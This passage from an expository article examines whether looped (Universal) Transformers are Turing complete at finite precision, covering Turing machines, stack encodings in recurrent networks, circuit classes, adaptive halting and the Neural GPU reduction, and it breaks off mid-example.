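# Depth-Recurrent Transformers and Turing Completeness under Finite Precision

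## Turing machines, Transformers and numerical precision

A looped (or depth-recurrent) Transformer is a neural network that repeatedly applies the same layer or block of layers to its input. An ordinary Transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, passes its input once through a stack of different layers. In 2018 Dehghani and colleagues proposed a looped design, the Universal Transformer, and argued that looping makes it Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. They also argued that a standard Transformer cannot be Turing complete at finite precision, where every number in the network occupies a fixed number of bits regardless of input length. Other theorists have disputed both claims, and much of the dispute is about which resources a machine or a network may use without limit.

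### Turing machines and two weaker machines

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the Turing machine as a model of calculation by fixed rules. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a transition table that gives, for each combination of current state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction in which the head moves, and the next state. The machine stops when it reaches a halting state.

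Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, works through a machine that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. B and E mark the two ends of the string, and X replaces each parenthesis the machine has processed.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | B | right | Scan |
| Scan | ( | ( | right | Scan |
| Scan | X | X | right | Scan |
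| Scan | ) | X | left | Match |
| Scan | E | E | left | Verify |
| Match | X | X | left | Match |
| Match | ( | X | right | Scan |
| Match | B | X | left | Reject |
| Verify | X | X | left | Verify |
| Verify | ( | X | left | Reject |
| Verify | B | B | right | Accept |

On the tape B ( ) E, the head moves right until it meets the closing parenthesis, crosses it out, then steps back and crosses out its partner. It then moves right to E, turns round, finds only crossed-out squares on the way back to B, and accepts after nine steps in total. The same eleven rules handle a string of a million parentheses, and only the running time and the amount of tape used grow.

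Turing also described a universal machine, which has one fixed table and can read a description of any other machine from its tape and imitate that machine step by step. One can therefore prove a system Turing complete by showing that it can imitate either every Turing machine or one universal machine. In both cases, the system needs a finite description, unlimited steps and unlimited memory.

A finite automaton reads its input once, from left to right. It has no tape to write on, so its current state is its only memory. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) defines a finite automaton in the usual way, by an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a function that maps each state and input symbol to the next state. Two states are enough to decide parity, which is whether a string of bits contains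 an odd number of 1s, because the automaton only has to switch state each time it reads a 1.

A finite automaton cannot recognise balanced parentheses. Suppose an automaton has 100 states and reads each of the 101 strings made of 0 to 100 opening parentheses. Two of these strings must leave it in the same state. If both are then followed by the number of closing parentheses that balances one of them, the automaton accepts both or rejects both, although only one is balanced. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages, which *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes as those that need no more memory as the sequence gets longer.

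A linear-space machine falls between a finite automaton and a full Turing machine in computational power. It can write on its tape, but the usable tape is only as long as the input, or a fixed multiple of that length. The parentheses machine is one example, because it never moves outside the end markers. For any given input, a linear-space machine has a finite number of configurations, equal to the number of states times the number of head positions times the number of ways to fill the tape. The parentheses machine on a four-square tape has 6 × 4 × 5^4 = 15,000. A linear-space machine that runs for more steps than it has configurations is in a loop and will never halt. The number of configurations grows exponentially with the input length, so linear space allows very long computations, but some problems that a Turing machine can solve need more memory.

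### What one Transformer layer does

A Transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the network's width. Apart from masking, the rest of the architecture does not depend on token order, so the network adds to each list a positional encoding, a second list of numbers that depends only on the token's position.

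Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. From the numbers at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying with a matrix of learned weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory, define the rest in three steps, where k is the length of a key:

```
score(i, j)  = query(i) · key(j) / √k
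weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over all m of exp(score(i, m))
result(i)    = sum over all j of weight(i, j) × value(j)
```

The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position i receives a weighted mix of the values at all positions, with the most weight on positions whose keys best match its query. In a language model, masking limits the mix to position i and earlier positions. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

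The feed-forward part treats every position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts have a residual connection, which adds their results to the existing numbers instead of replacing them, so later layers can still read what earlier ones computed. Real models also rescale the numbers in each layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this normalisation out of their definition and warn that it can drastically change what the architecture can compute.

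Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which reads only the best-matching positions. Softmax gives three positions with scores 0, 0 and 5 weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, and multiplying the scores by ten makes the third weight almost exactly 1. Bates multiplies scores by 9,999 and gets exact lookup from an ordinary softmax. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) defines unique hard attention as taking either the leftmost or the rightmost of the positions tied for the best score. Average hard attention takes the mean of all t tied positions, which introduces fractions such as 1/t that need more bits as t grows.

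A Transformer with 30 layers performs 30 rounds of attention whether its input has ten tokens or a million. It can compute for longer by applying more layers or by generating more tokens. A looped Transformer applies more layers without adding parameters by running the same block repeatedly, and the loop count is the number of times the block runs. In a chain of thought, the model generates an intermediate token, appends it to the input, and runs the entire network again on the longer sequence.

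Looping rewrites the same lists of numbers, one per position, so at fixed width and finite precision its memory stays proportional to the input length unless someone adds blank padding tokens as workspace. A chain of thought adds a position with every step, so its memory can grow until it fills the context window, the stretch of recent tokens the model can read.

### A whole stack in one fraction

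Numerical precision matters because a single number with unlimited bits can hold an unlimited amount of data. The classic demonstration concerns recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and stores what it retains from the input in a fixed-length state. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) studied networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous state and the input, then applies a function σ that sets negative values to 0, sets values above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

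Their construction starts by cutting the Turing machine's tape at the head. The squares to the left form one stack and the squares to the right form another, each with the square nearest the head on top. To move the head one square to the right, the machine transfers the top symbol of the right stack to the left stack. A finite control unit with two stacks of bits can therefore compute whatever a Turing machine can.

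Each stack then becomes one fraction, written in base 4, with the top of the stack as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0, the digit 3 for a stored 1, and an empty stack is the number 0. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down is 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Every stack operation is now simple arithmetic on the fraction q:

| Operation | Formula | For q = 55/64 |
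|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Remove the top symbol b | 4q − 2b − 1 | 7/16, the stack 0, 1 |
| Put a symbol b on top | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 | with b = 0: 119/256, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | σ(4q) | 1 |

This choice of digits makes the reading step work. A stack with 0 on top always has a value below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top always has a value of at least 3/4, so σ(4q − 2) can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between them. In plain binary, stacks with different top symbols could have values arbitrarily close together, and no unit of fixed steepness could separate them.

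The network's units only add, so it must also choose between operations without multiplying two of its own numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag use a control signal c, equal to 0 or 1, to push the unwanted result below zero, where σ returns 0. To keep the stack when c = 0 and remove the top symbol b when c = 1, the network computes σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c). When c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q. When c = 1, the second term is 0 and the first is the removal formula.

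Together, these pieces form a network of 1,058 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, taking about four network steps for each step of the machine. The number of units and their weights are the same for every input. Only the fractions get longer, by two bits for every stored symbol. The weights have to be rational numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag note that with arbitrary real weights the same kind of network could compute functions that no Turing machine can, because an infinitely long weight can hold an infinitely long table of answers.

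The construction also departs from practice by loading the entire input into the network's state before it starts computing, whereas recurrent networks in use do a fixed amount of work on each token as they read it, as Korsky and Berwick (2019) point out in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that storing a tape inside single neurons quickly runs into hardware limits. For example, one version of Bates's software packs the stacks in base 40 into 64-bit numbers, which have 53 bits for their digits. Each removal multiplies the rounding error by 40, so the network can reliably remove only about nine symbols, enough for parentheses strings of length eight. By the same arithmetic, base 4 would allow about 26.

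### The same network with fixed-size numbers

If every number in a recurrent network's state has a fixed number of bits, the network is a finite automaton. Korsky and Berwick prove this by noting that a state of m numbers with k bits each can take at most 2^(mk) values. An automaton with one state for each value, which moves between them as the network would on each input symbol, accepts the same strings. Korsky and Berwick also prove the converse, that a network with one unit for each pair of symbol and automaton state can imitate any finite automaton, so finite-precision recurrent networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

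Siegelmann and Sontag's network of 1,058 units, at 32 bits each, has at most 2^33,856 states. No physical process could visit them all, but the number is the same for every input, so the network cannot simulate every Turing machine. Once the input has ended, the network must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat the same cycle forever, so more computing time does not help.

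The literature therefore describes recurrent networks both as Turing complete and as only finite automata. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out that both descriptions are true, under different assumptions about arithmetic. They add that "finite precision" does not fully specify the arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 is 0 while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) is 1, and the order of operations can therefore change what a network computes. In their case study, diagonal state-space models (a modern recurrent design) cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic but can with unsigned integers.

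The automaton argument does not apply directly to Transformers, because a Transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position, so its memory grows with the input even at finite precision. Finite precision limits its attention instead. Softmax weights sum to one, and a fixed format has a smallest positive number. If that number were 1/1,000 and a layer spread its attention evenly over 5,000 positions, each weight would be 1/5,000 and would round to zero. Li and Cotterell prove more generally that at fixed precision only a bounded number of softmax weights can be nonzero, however long the input.

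Theorists often avoid this by letting precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens that means about 20 bits, enough to store a position or a count. Constant precision comes in two versions. Some authors round after every operation. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) rounds every number passed between parts of the network but allows wider temporary storage during long sums, which is closer to how hardware behaves.

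### Circuits, and one network against many

Boolean circuits provide a measure of depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A circuit is a fixed diagram of gates that takes n bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class AC^d contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order log^d n can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. TC^d also allows gates that take a majority vote. At d = 0 the depth is constant. NC is the union of these classes over all d, and contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve very fast with a reasonable number of processors. P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Each class in the sequence AC^0, TC^0, AC^1, TC^1, ..., NC, P contains the ones before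 it.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, is the standard example of a problem outside AC^0. A depth-two circuit that takes an OR of ANDs needs 2^(n−1) AND gates, one for each string with an odd number of ones, because changing any single bit changes the answer and so each gate must read every bit. Steifer cites Håstad's general bound that a circuit of fixed depth d needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)). TC^0 circuits avoid this growth because they can use majority gates to count the ones. A tree of pairwise comparisons also avoids it by using more depth, computing parity in about log n levels.

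According to theorems collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in AC^0 at constant precision and only problems in TC^0 at logarithmic precision. At constant precision it therefore cannot compute parity on inputs of every length, although a two-state automaton can. If the same block runs log^d n times, the circuit that simulates it becomes deeper by that factor, and the limits rise to AC^d and TC^d. How much the extra depth adds is partly conjecture, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, as of August 2026, nobody had proved even that TC^0 differs from P.

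A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. An unrestricted family can compute functions that no Turing machine can. For example, let the nth circuit always output 1 if the nth Turing machine halts when it starts on a blank tape, and always output 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial, but together they decide which Turing machines halt on a blank tape. Theorists therefore usually require the family to be uniform, which means that one simple program must print the nth circuit when given n.

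The same distinction applies to neural networks. A single network has fixed weights, width and precision and takes inputs of every length, while a family has a different network for each length. Siegelmann and Sontag's network of 1,058 units uses the same weights for every input but has unlimited precision. Steifer's hybrid of attention and recurrence has constant precision, but its width grows with the logarithm of the input length, so a sufficiently longer input needs a wider network. This growth is hard to avoid when a model distinguishes positions by their encodings, because a fixed number of fixed-size numbers can label only finitely many positions.

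Bates's Transformer version of the parentheses machine, which follows a construction by Wei, Chen and Ma, is exact in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the user must choose the maximum number of steps in advance. For 100 steps, the network stores 59 numbers per position and has seven adders to update the head's position, because seven bits are enough to count 100 steps. A computation of 1,000 steps needs ten adders and more numbers per position, and therefore different weights. Constructions like this show that for every length of computation, some finite-precision network suffices. Whether one such network can suffice for all lengths is a separate and harder question.

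## How the Universal Transformer works

The Universal Transformer applies one Transformer layer repeatedly, with the same weights each time. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues built it in encoder-decoder form, the usual arrangement for translation at the time, in *Universal Transformers* (2018). The encoder turns the input into a set of vectors, and the decoder reads those vectors while it produces the output one symbol at a time. Both the encoder and the decoder repeat their layer. Each application of the layer is a step, and T is the number of steps.

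### Where the design came from

The repeated steps come from research on networks that learn algorithms from examples. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connects a network called the controller to a separate memory matrix. At each step the controller reads a weighted average of the matrix's rows, then erases and adds to some of them. The weights come partly from comparing a key with every row and applying a softmax, much as attention does in a Transformer. Every operation is smooth, so gradient descent can train the whole machine.

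The controller performs its reads and writes one after another, and Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) argued in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* that this long serial chain makes it hard to train. Their Neural GPU writes the entire input into its starting state, then updates all parts of the state in parallel by applying the same small stack of convolutions n times for an input of n symbols. A convolution computes the new value at each place from a small window of neighbouring places. Kaiser and Sutskever used a window of three, and each application of the stack carries information at most four places, so the first of 1,000 symbols can affect the last only after 250 applications.

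The Universal Transformer keeps the Neural GPU's parallel, repeated update and adds attention, which connects any two positions in a single step. *Moving Beyond Translation with the Universal Transformer* (Gouws and Dehghani, 2018) reports that the two older models did well on algorithmic tasks but failed at large-scale language tasks, while the Transformer did well on language tasks but failed at algorithmic ones. The rule for deciding when to stop repeating the update comes from *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016).

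### The state matrix and the update

The encoder keeps its working state in a matrix H with one row for each of the m input tokens and one column for each of the d numbers that make up the width. The starting matrix H^0 holds the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before any processing. Step t computes H^t from H^(t−1) in two parts:

```
A^t = LayerNorm( H^(t−1) + SelfAttention( H^(t−1) + P^t ) )
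H^t = LayerNorm( A^t + Transition( A^t ) )
```

P^t encodes position and step, and also has m rows and d columns. Self-attention mixes information between rows, as in an ordinary Transformer layer, and the transition function then transforms the result. The terms H^(t−1) and A^t outside the two functions are the residual connections. LayerNorm rescales each row to a standard mean and spread. One version of the 2018 paper prints A^(t−1) in the second line, but A^(t−1) has no value at the first step. The lines above follow the restatement in *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses A^t.

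The attention matrices contain about 4d² weights, roughly a million at a width of 512, whether the layer runs twice or two thousand times.

The encoding P^t has a sine or cosine term for the position and another for the step:

```
P^t[pos, 2j]   = sin(pos / 10000^(2j/d)) + sin(t / 10000^(2j/d))
P^t[pos, 2j+1] = cos(pos / 10000^(2j/d)) + cos(t / 10000^(2j/d))
```

Here j numbers the pairs of columns. The first pair changes quickly from one position to the next, and later pairs change more and more slowly. At width 4, the encoding added to the token at position 3 at step 2 is (1.05, −1.41, 0.05, 2.00). The original Transformer adds its encoding once, before the first layer, while the Universal Transformer adds P^t at every step. The step term indicates how many times the shared layer has already run. Layers in an ordinary stack don't need this signal because each has its own weights.

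Because the formula adds the two terms, position 3 at step 2 has the same encoding as position 2 at step 3. This doesn't cause confusion between tokens within a single step, since the step term is the same in every row. At finite precision, however, d numbers can label only finitely many steps or positions.

After T steps the encoder passes H^T to the decoder. The decoder runs the same kind of loop, but its self-attention is masked and it has an extra attention operation between self-attention and the transition. This operation takes its queries from the decoder's rows and its keys and values from H^T. A matrix and a softmax then turn the decoder's final state into probabilities for the next symbol. The encoder runs once per input, and the decoder runs once per output symbol.

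### Two transition functions

Dehghani and colleagues used one of two transition functions, depending on the task. One is the feed-forward network of the ordinary Transformer. It processes each row separately, so in this version only attention moves information between tokens.

The other is a separable convolution, which lets each row read its neighbours directly. It first slides a small window down each column separately, then uses a matrix to mix the columns within each row. For a window of three and a width of 512, this takes about 264,000 weights, against 786,000 for an ordinary convolution that does both steps at once.

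The choice between the convolutional and feed-forward versions matters for the theory, because the 2018 argument for Turing completeness switches attention off and relies on the convolution alone. As it stands, the argument does not apply to the feed-forward version, which Dehghani and colleagues trained for translation without the halting mechanism.

Some recent looped models combine the two functions. Gao and colleagues put a convolution with a window of two inside the feed-forward network of their model, and removing it lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI 1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, from 53.8% to 45.3%. Applying the convolution to the inputs of attention instead did not improve performance and often hurt it.

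### Recurrence over depth and over the sequence

A recurrent network loops over the sequence one token at a time, while the Universal Transformer loops over depth and revises every row at each step. The number of steps need not depend on the number of tokens. On an input of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent network with a state of 512 numbers performs 1,000 updates in sequence and carries 512 numbers from each update to the next. A Universal Transformer of width 512 that runs for six steps carries 512,000 numbers from each step to the next. Dehghani and colleagues describe their model as a block of recurrent networks, one per token with shared weights, in which each network can read the others' previous states. They liken ordinary recurrent networks, which have fixed-size memory, to automata.

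Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, compare this design with a compromise in which a Transformer reads the sequence in chunks and passes a fixed number of memory vectors from each chunk to the next. With finite precision and fixed-size chunks, such a model is still a finite automaton, by the same counting argument that applies to recurrent networks.

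Gouws and Dehghani give three ways to set the loop count: a fixed number, the length of the input, or a number the model computes. With a fixed number, the Universal Transformer is an ordinary Transformer whose layers all have the same weights. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea use the expression MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4) to show why a fixed number can be too small. The network must find the minimum, 7, before the sum, 16, and the sum before the maximum. Attention gives every position access to every other from the start, but these three operations still have to happen in order, and deeper nesting requires more operations in sequence.

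### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time for recurrent networks, so that they could spend more steps on some inputs than on others. After each step n, an extra unit computes a halting probability h_n between 0 and 1 from the current state s_n. The rest is bookkeeping:

```
h_n    = sigmoid( W · s_n + b )
N      = the first n at which h_1 + ... + h_n ≥ 1 − ε
R      = 1 − ( h_1 + ... + h_(N−1) )
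output = h_1 · s_1 + ... + h_(N−1) · s_(N−1) + R · s_N
```

The network stops at step N, when the running total reaches the threshold 1 − ε. The remainder R is the weight left over for the last step, so the weights always add up to one. Graves set ε to 0.01, which allows the network to stop after a single step, because a sigmoid's output never quite reaches 1.

A network that sets its own N tends to run for as long as it can, because extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training objective, τ × (N + R), where τ controls how heavily computation is penalized, and found the results quite sensitive to τ. A hard limit on N, 100 in most of the experiments, guards against very long runs early in training. In one test, a small network received 64 numbers at once and had to determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Its average error was almost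 40% without the mechanism, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the mechanism with a τ of 0.03 or less reduced the average error to below 5%.

The output is a weighted average of states. This makes sense only if a point between two states has an intermediate meaning. Graves assumes that this is roughly true, and adds that the weight tends to concentrate on a single step during training. A network that simulates a Turing machine would need that concentration, because an average of two machine configurations is generally not a configuration. It would also need very small halting probabilities before the last step. To run for a million steps, the halting unit's output must average less than one in a million.

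### One token, step by step

The Universal Transformer gives each position its own halting probability and running total. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a token's halting probabilities at successive steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Step | Halting probability | Running total | Weight in Graves's average | Share of the output in the 2018 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.034 |
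| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3, stop | 0.2 | 0.200 |

At step 4 the total passes 0.99, so the token stops and the fourth state receives the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The code then copies the token's output unchanged through later steps while other tokens continue. The loop ends when every token has stopped or reached a preset maximum number of steps.

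The last two columns differ because the code printed in the appendix of *Universal Transformers* does not compute Graves's average. At each step it multiplies the new state by that step's weight w and the output so far by 1 − w. The first state gets a weight of 0.1, which the next three steps multiply by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The four states' final weights add up to only 0.698, and the rest of the weight falls on the output's initial value, which is all zeros.

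The code also departs from Graves's scheme at the maximum number of steps. If the maximum were three, this token would stop at a total of 0.8 and the code would never assign the missing 0.2, whereas Graves gives the whole remainder to the last permitted step. The code also freezes only the token's output and keeps transforming the working state that other tokens read through attention.

In *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023), Tan, Shen and colleagues call the 2018 version of halting difficult to interpret, and warn that repeated multiplication by 1 − w can make the gradients vanishingly small. They treat each halting probability as the chance that a token stops at that step, given that it has not already stopped. The token in the table would then stop with probability 0.1 at step 1, 0.27 at step 2, 0.252 at step 3 and 0.189 at step 4, and would continue past step 4 with probability 0.189.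 In their model, other tokens attend to the token's average state, weighted by these probabilities. During training, *PonderNet* (2021) averages the loss over the possible stopping points instead of averaging states.

The conditional reading has a weakness that Graves reported in 2016. Networks trained to minimise the expected number of steps put most of the probability on step 1, ran for many more steps, and made the final vectors large enough to dominate the average.

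### Step counts in trained models

Dehghani and colleagues measured how many steps their model took on bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic tasks that ask questions about short stories. For these tasks, each row of the state matrix stands for a whole sentence. Answering "Where is the apple?", for example, may require combining one sentence about Mary taking the apple with another about where she went. The model averaged 2.3 ± 0.8 steps on tasks that need one supporting fact, 3.1 ± 1.1 on those that need two, and 3.8 ± 2.2 on those that need three.

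The average number of steps rises with the number of facts, although the spreads are about as large as the differences between the averages. In the three-fact stories, which are much longer and full of irrelevant sentences, many rows stopped at step 1 or 2 and only a few went further. The step counts therefore follow the reasoning required more closely than the length of the input. They are also small, with the best model with halting averaging 8.2 steps on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

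The learned step counts depend heavily on the starting value of the bias b, which Dehghani and colleagues do not report. Graves set it to 1, which gives a first halting probability of about 0.73 and stops the network after one or two steps. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a single-layer Universal Transformer with a maximum of 18 steps on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model never worked without memory tokens, which are extra learned vectors that serve as workspace. With memory tokens and a bias of 0, only four of ten training runs solved more than a fifth of the puzzles. A bias of −3 lowers the first halting probability to about 0.05, so tokens run for the maximum number of steps at the start of training. With this bias, all nine runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles.

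Sapunov found that the time penalty also needs care. In a run that applied the penalty from the start, the model settled at 3.7 steps and solved 3.8% of the puzzles. When Sapunov phased the penalty in over 20,000 training steps, the average number of steps fell from about 17 to 11.4 with no loss of accuracy.

All these models cap the number of loops, which Ray Chowdhury and Caragea consider necessary in practice to limit delay and computation. Gao and colleagues allow at most 16 rounds of eight loops through a four-layer block, or 512 layer applications. Such a cap limits the network's depth however its halting unit behaves. The 2018 argument for Turing completeness does not depend on the halting unit, but it requires the number of loops to grow with the input.

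## The case that looping makes a finite-precision Transformer Turing complete

Dehghani and colleagues give two short arguments for calling their model universal. *Universal Transformers* argues in an appendix that a standard Transformer cannot be Turing complete at finite precision. The discussion section argues that the looped model can be, because it can imitate the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever had already described as computationally universal. Both arguments skip steps, and the second falls short of its conclusion unless the model gets more loops, more memory and, for one version, a way to find neighbouring positions.

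### Why a fixed stack falls short

The appendix's argument depends on the distinction between total work and sequential work. A standard Transformer performs more operations in total on a longer input, because every layer processes every token. But the number of operations it must perform one after another depends only on the number of layers, so it stays the same. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that this constant depth rules out universality at finite precision. A Universal Transformer avoids the limit if its loop count grows with the input, even if a fixed rule sets the count, such as one loop per token.

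Weight sharing makes the variable loop count possible because a shared layer can run again, while a trained stack of 30 different layers has no weights for a 31st. Gouws and Dehghani call the variable number of applications "the crucial difference" between the two designs.

The appendix does not explain why constant depth excludes universality, but the reason follows from the number of operations. A stack of L layers compares each of n tokens with every other, so at fixed width it performs on the order of L × n² operations and then stops. A Turing machine can simulate this in polynomial time. Some computable problems provably need more than polynomial time, such as deciding whether a given Turing machine halts within k steps when k is written in binary, so no fixed stack can solve that problem in a single pass.

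The same count works if the numbers have polynomially many bits, so the conclusion about a single pass does not depend on finite precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that constant-depth Transformers are still limited to TC^0 when width and precision grow polynomially with input length.

### The Neural GPU and the reduction to it

The Neural GPU keeps its state in a grid that Kaiser and Sutskever call a mental image. For n input symbols the grid has n rows and w columns, with a list of m numbers in each place. In the main experiments w was 4 and m was 24, which gives each symbol 96 numbers of working space. The embeddings of the symbols fill the first column, and every other place starts at zero. One layer then turns the current image s into a new one:

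```
u     = σ( U' * s + B' )
r     = σ( U'' * s + B'' )
new s = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh( U * (r ⊙ s) + B )
```

Here * is a convolution, ⊙ multiplies two images place by place, and σ (this time the sigmoid) maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The update gate u sets how much of the old value each place keeps, and the reset gate r sets how much of the old value enters the proposed new one. The convolution treats places beyond the edges of the grid as zeros. The network applies two such layers in turn, repeats the pair n times, and reads its answer from the first column.

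Kaiser and Sutskever support the claim of universality by comparing the network to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that all update at once by the same rule. The rule reads only a cell and its neighbours. Cellular automata can simulate Turing machines, and their parallelism makes them fast at some tasks, such as multiplying two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. The comparison is an analogy and doesn't prove universality. Kaiser and Sutskever note that cellular automata have discrete states and no gates, and call these differences "large exceptions".

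Dehghani and colleagues write that their network becomes "exactly a Neural GPU" if one ignores the decoder, sets self-attention together with its residual connection to the identity function, uses a convolution as the transition function, and sets the number of steps to the input length.

The first line of the encoder's update adds the output of attention to the old state H. If the matrix that produces this output is all zeros, the line returns H unchanged, apart from normalisation. This also removes the encoding of position and step, which enters only through attention's input. The repeated convolution then does all the computation.

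The word "exactly" needs two qualifications. The Neural GPU multiplies numbers by gates, which an ordinary separable convolution does not do, so the transition function would have to be the whole gated unit. The Universal Transformer also applies layer normalisation in every loop, which the Neural GPU does not. Neither difference rules out universality. A cellular automaton needs no gates, and a network can neutralise the normalisation by storing each bit b alongside 1 − b. Every row then has the same mean and spread, so normalisation changes all rows in the same fixed way.

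Dehghani and colleagues also say that the Neural Turing Machine's reads and writes fit into the parallel update, but they give no construction.

### Enough loops and enough tape

A loop count equal to the input length allows only linearly many steps, and many computations need more. The parentheses machine described earlier needs 2k² + 4k + 3 steps on k nested pairs. For a string of 1,000 symbols, k is 500 and the machine takes 502,003 steps, but the reduction allows only 1,000 loops.

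A parallel program can check parentheses faster than that machine, but parallelism does not help enough in general. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) put the Neural GPU's total work at order n², because it makes n passes over n symbols, while an ordinary recurrent network does work of order n. Order n² is enough for long multiplication, but it is still polynomial, so the count that rules out a fixed stack also rules out a network with one loop per symbol. They remark that the model could in principle be unrolled for enough steps to solve even NP-hard problems, though they thought it very unlikely that gradient descent could train a network that deep.

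The appendix is less restrictive than the reduction because the loop count can be any function of the input length. For a machine that halts on every input, the longest running time on inputs of length n is a suitable function. No computable function works for a universal machine, which halts on some inputs and runs forever on others, because a computable limit on its halting times would make it possible to decide whether a computation halts by running it up to that limit. The loop must therefore continue until the simulated machine stops.

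The 2018 halting unit can provide the signal. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of −200 rounds to exactly 0, so a token's running total can stay at zero for any number of loops. The sigmoid of 200 rounds to exactly 1, which stops the token and puts all the weight on its final state. However, the simulation would have to run without the preset maximum number of steps in the 2018 code.

The other gap is memory. *Universal Transformers* claims universality only "given sufficient memory", but its encoder has one row per input token and no rule for adding rows. At finite precision, such a network has only linear space, however long it runs. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) raise the same objection to the Neural GPU in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Cellular automata are Turing complete if the number of cells is unbounded, whereas the Neural GPU's number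 of cells is proportional to the length of its input. They write that padding the input with dummy symbols is "only a partial solution", because nobody can decide in advance how much memory a computation will need.

Pérez and colleagues solve the problem by storing more in each cell. They prove that a Neural GPU with no extra cells can simulate Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, which encodes a whole stack as one fraction. Unlike the cellular-automaton argument, which is an analogy, their proof is rigorous, but it needs numbers of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply at finite precision. A finite-precision network can be Turing complete only if its tape grows while it runs.

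The network must also be able to detect the ends of its tape. Pérez and colleagues show that a Neural GPU with the same weights at every position loses Turing completeness if its convolution wraps around, so that the last cell is next to the first. On the inputs 0101 and 010101, every 0 then has a 1 on each side and every 1 has a 0 on each side, so the network can't determine which string is longer, however many times it loops. The original design avoids this by padding the tape with zeros beyond its edges.

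### Finding the neighbouring cell

A Turing machine's head moves one square at a time, so a simulation must pass information between adjacent cells. A convolution with a window of three does this directly. In the feed-forward version of the 2018 model, setting attention to the identity would stop information from passing between rows. Pérez and colleagues point out that a Neural GPU with a window one cell wide is similarly limited. Each cell's value depends only on its own previous value, so the model is not Turing complete, whatever the model's width.

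In the feed-forward version, attention must therefore fetch the neighbour's contents. Position 8 can read position 7 only if position 7 has a key that no other position shares, and telling N positions apart takes log₂ N bits at each position. Svete and colleagues call the product of a Transformer's width and precision its volume, and point out that it must therefore grow at least in proportion to log N. If width and precision are fixed, positional encodings repeat on a long enough tape, and Pérez and colleagues observe that they then only enlarge the input alphabet.

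Suppose a network has only four labels, and numbers the positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Consider these two strings, each followed by an end marker:

```
label     1 2 3 4 1 2
string A  ( ( ) ( ) )
string B  ) ( ) ( ( )
```

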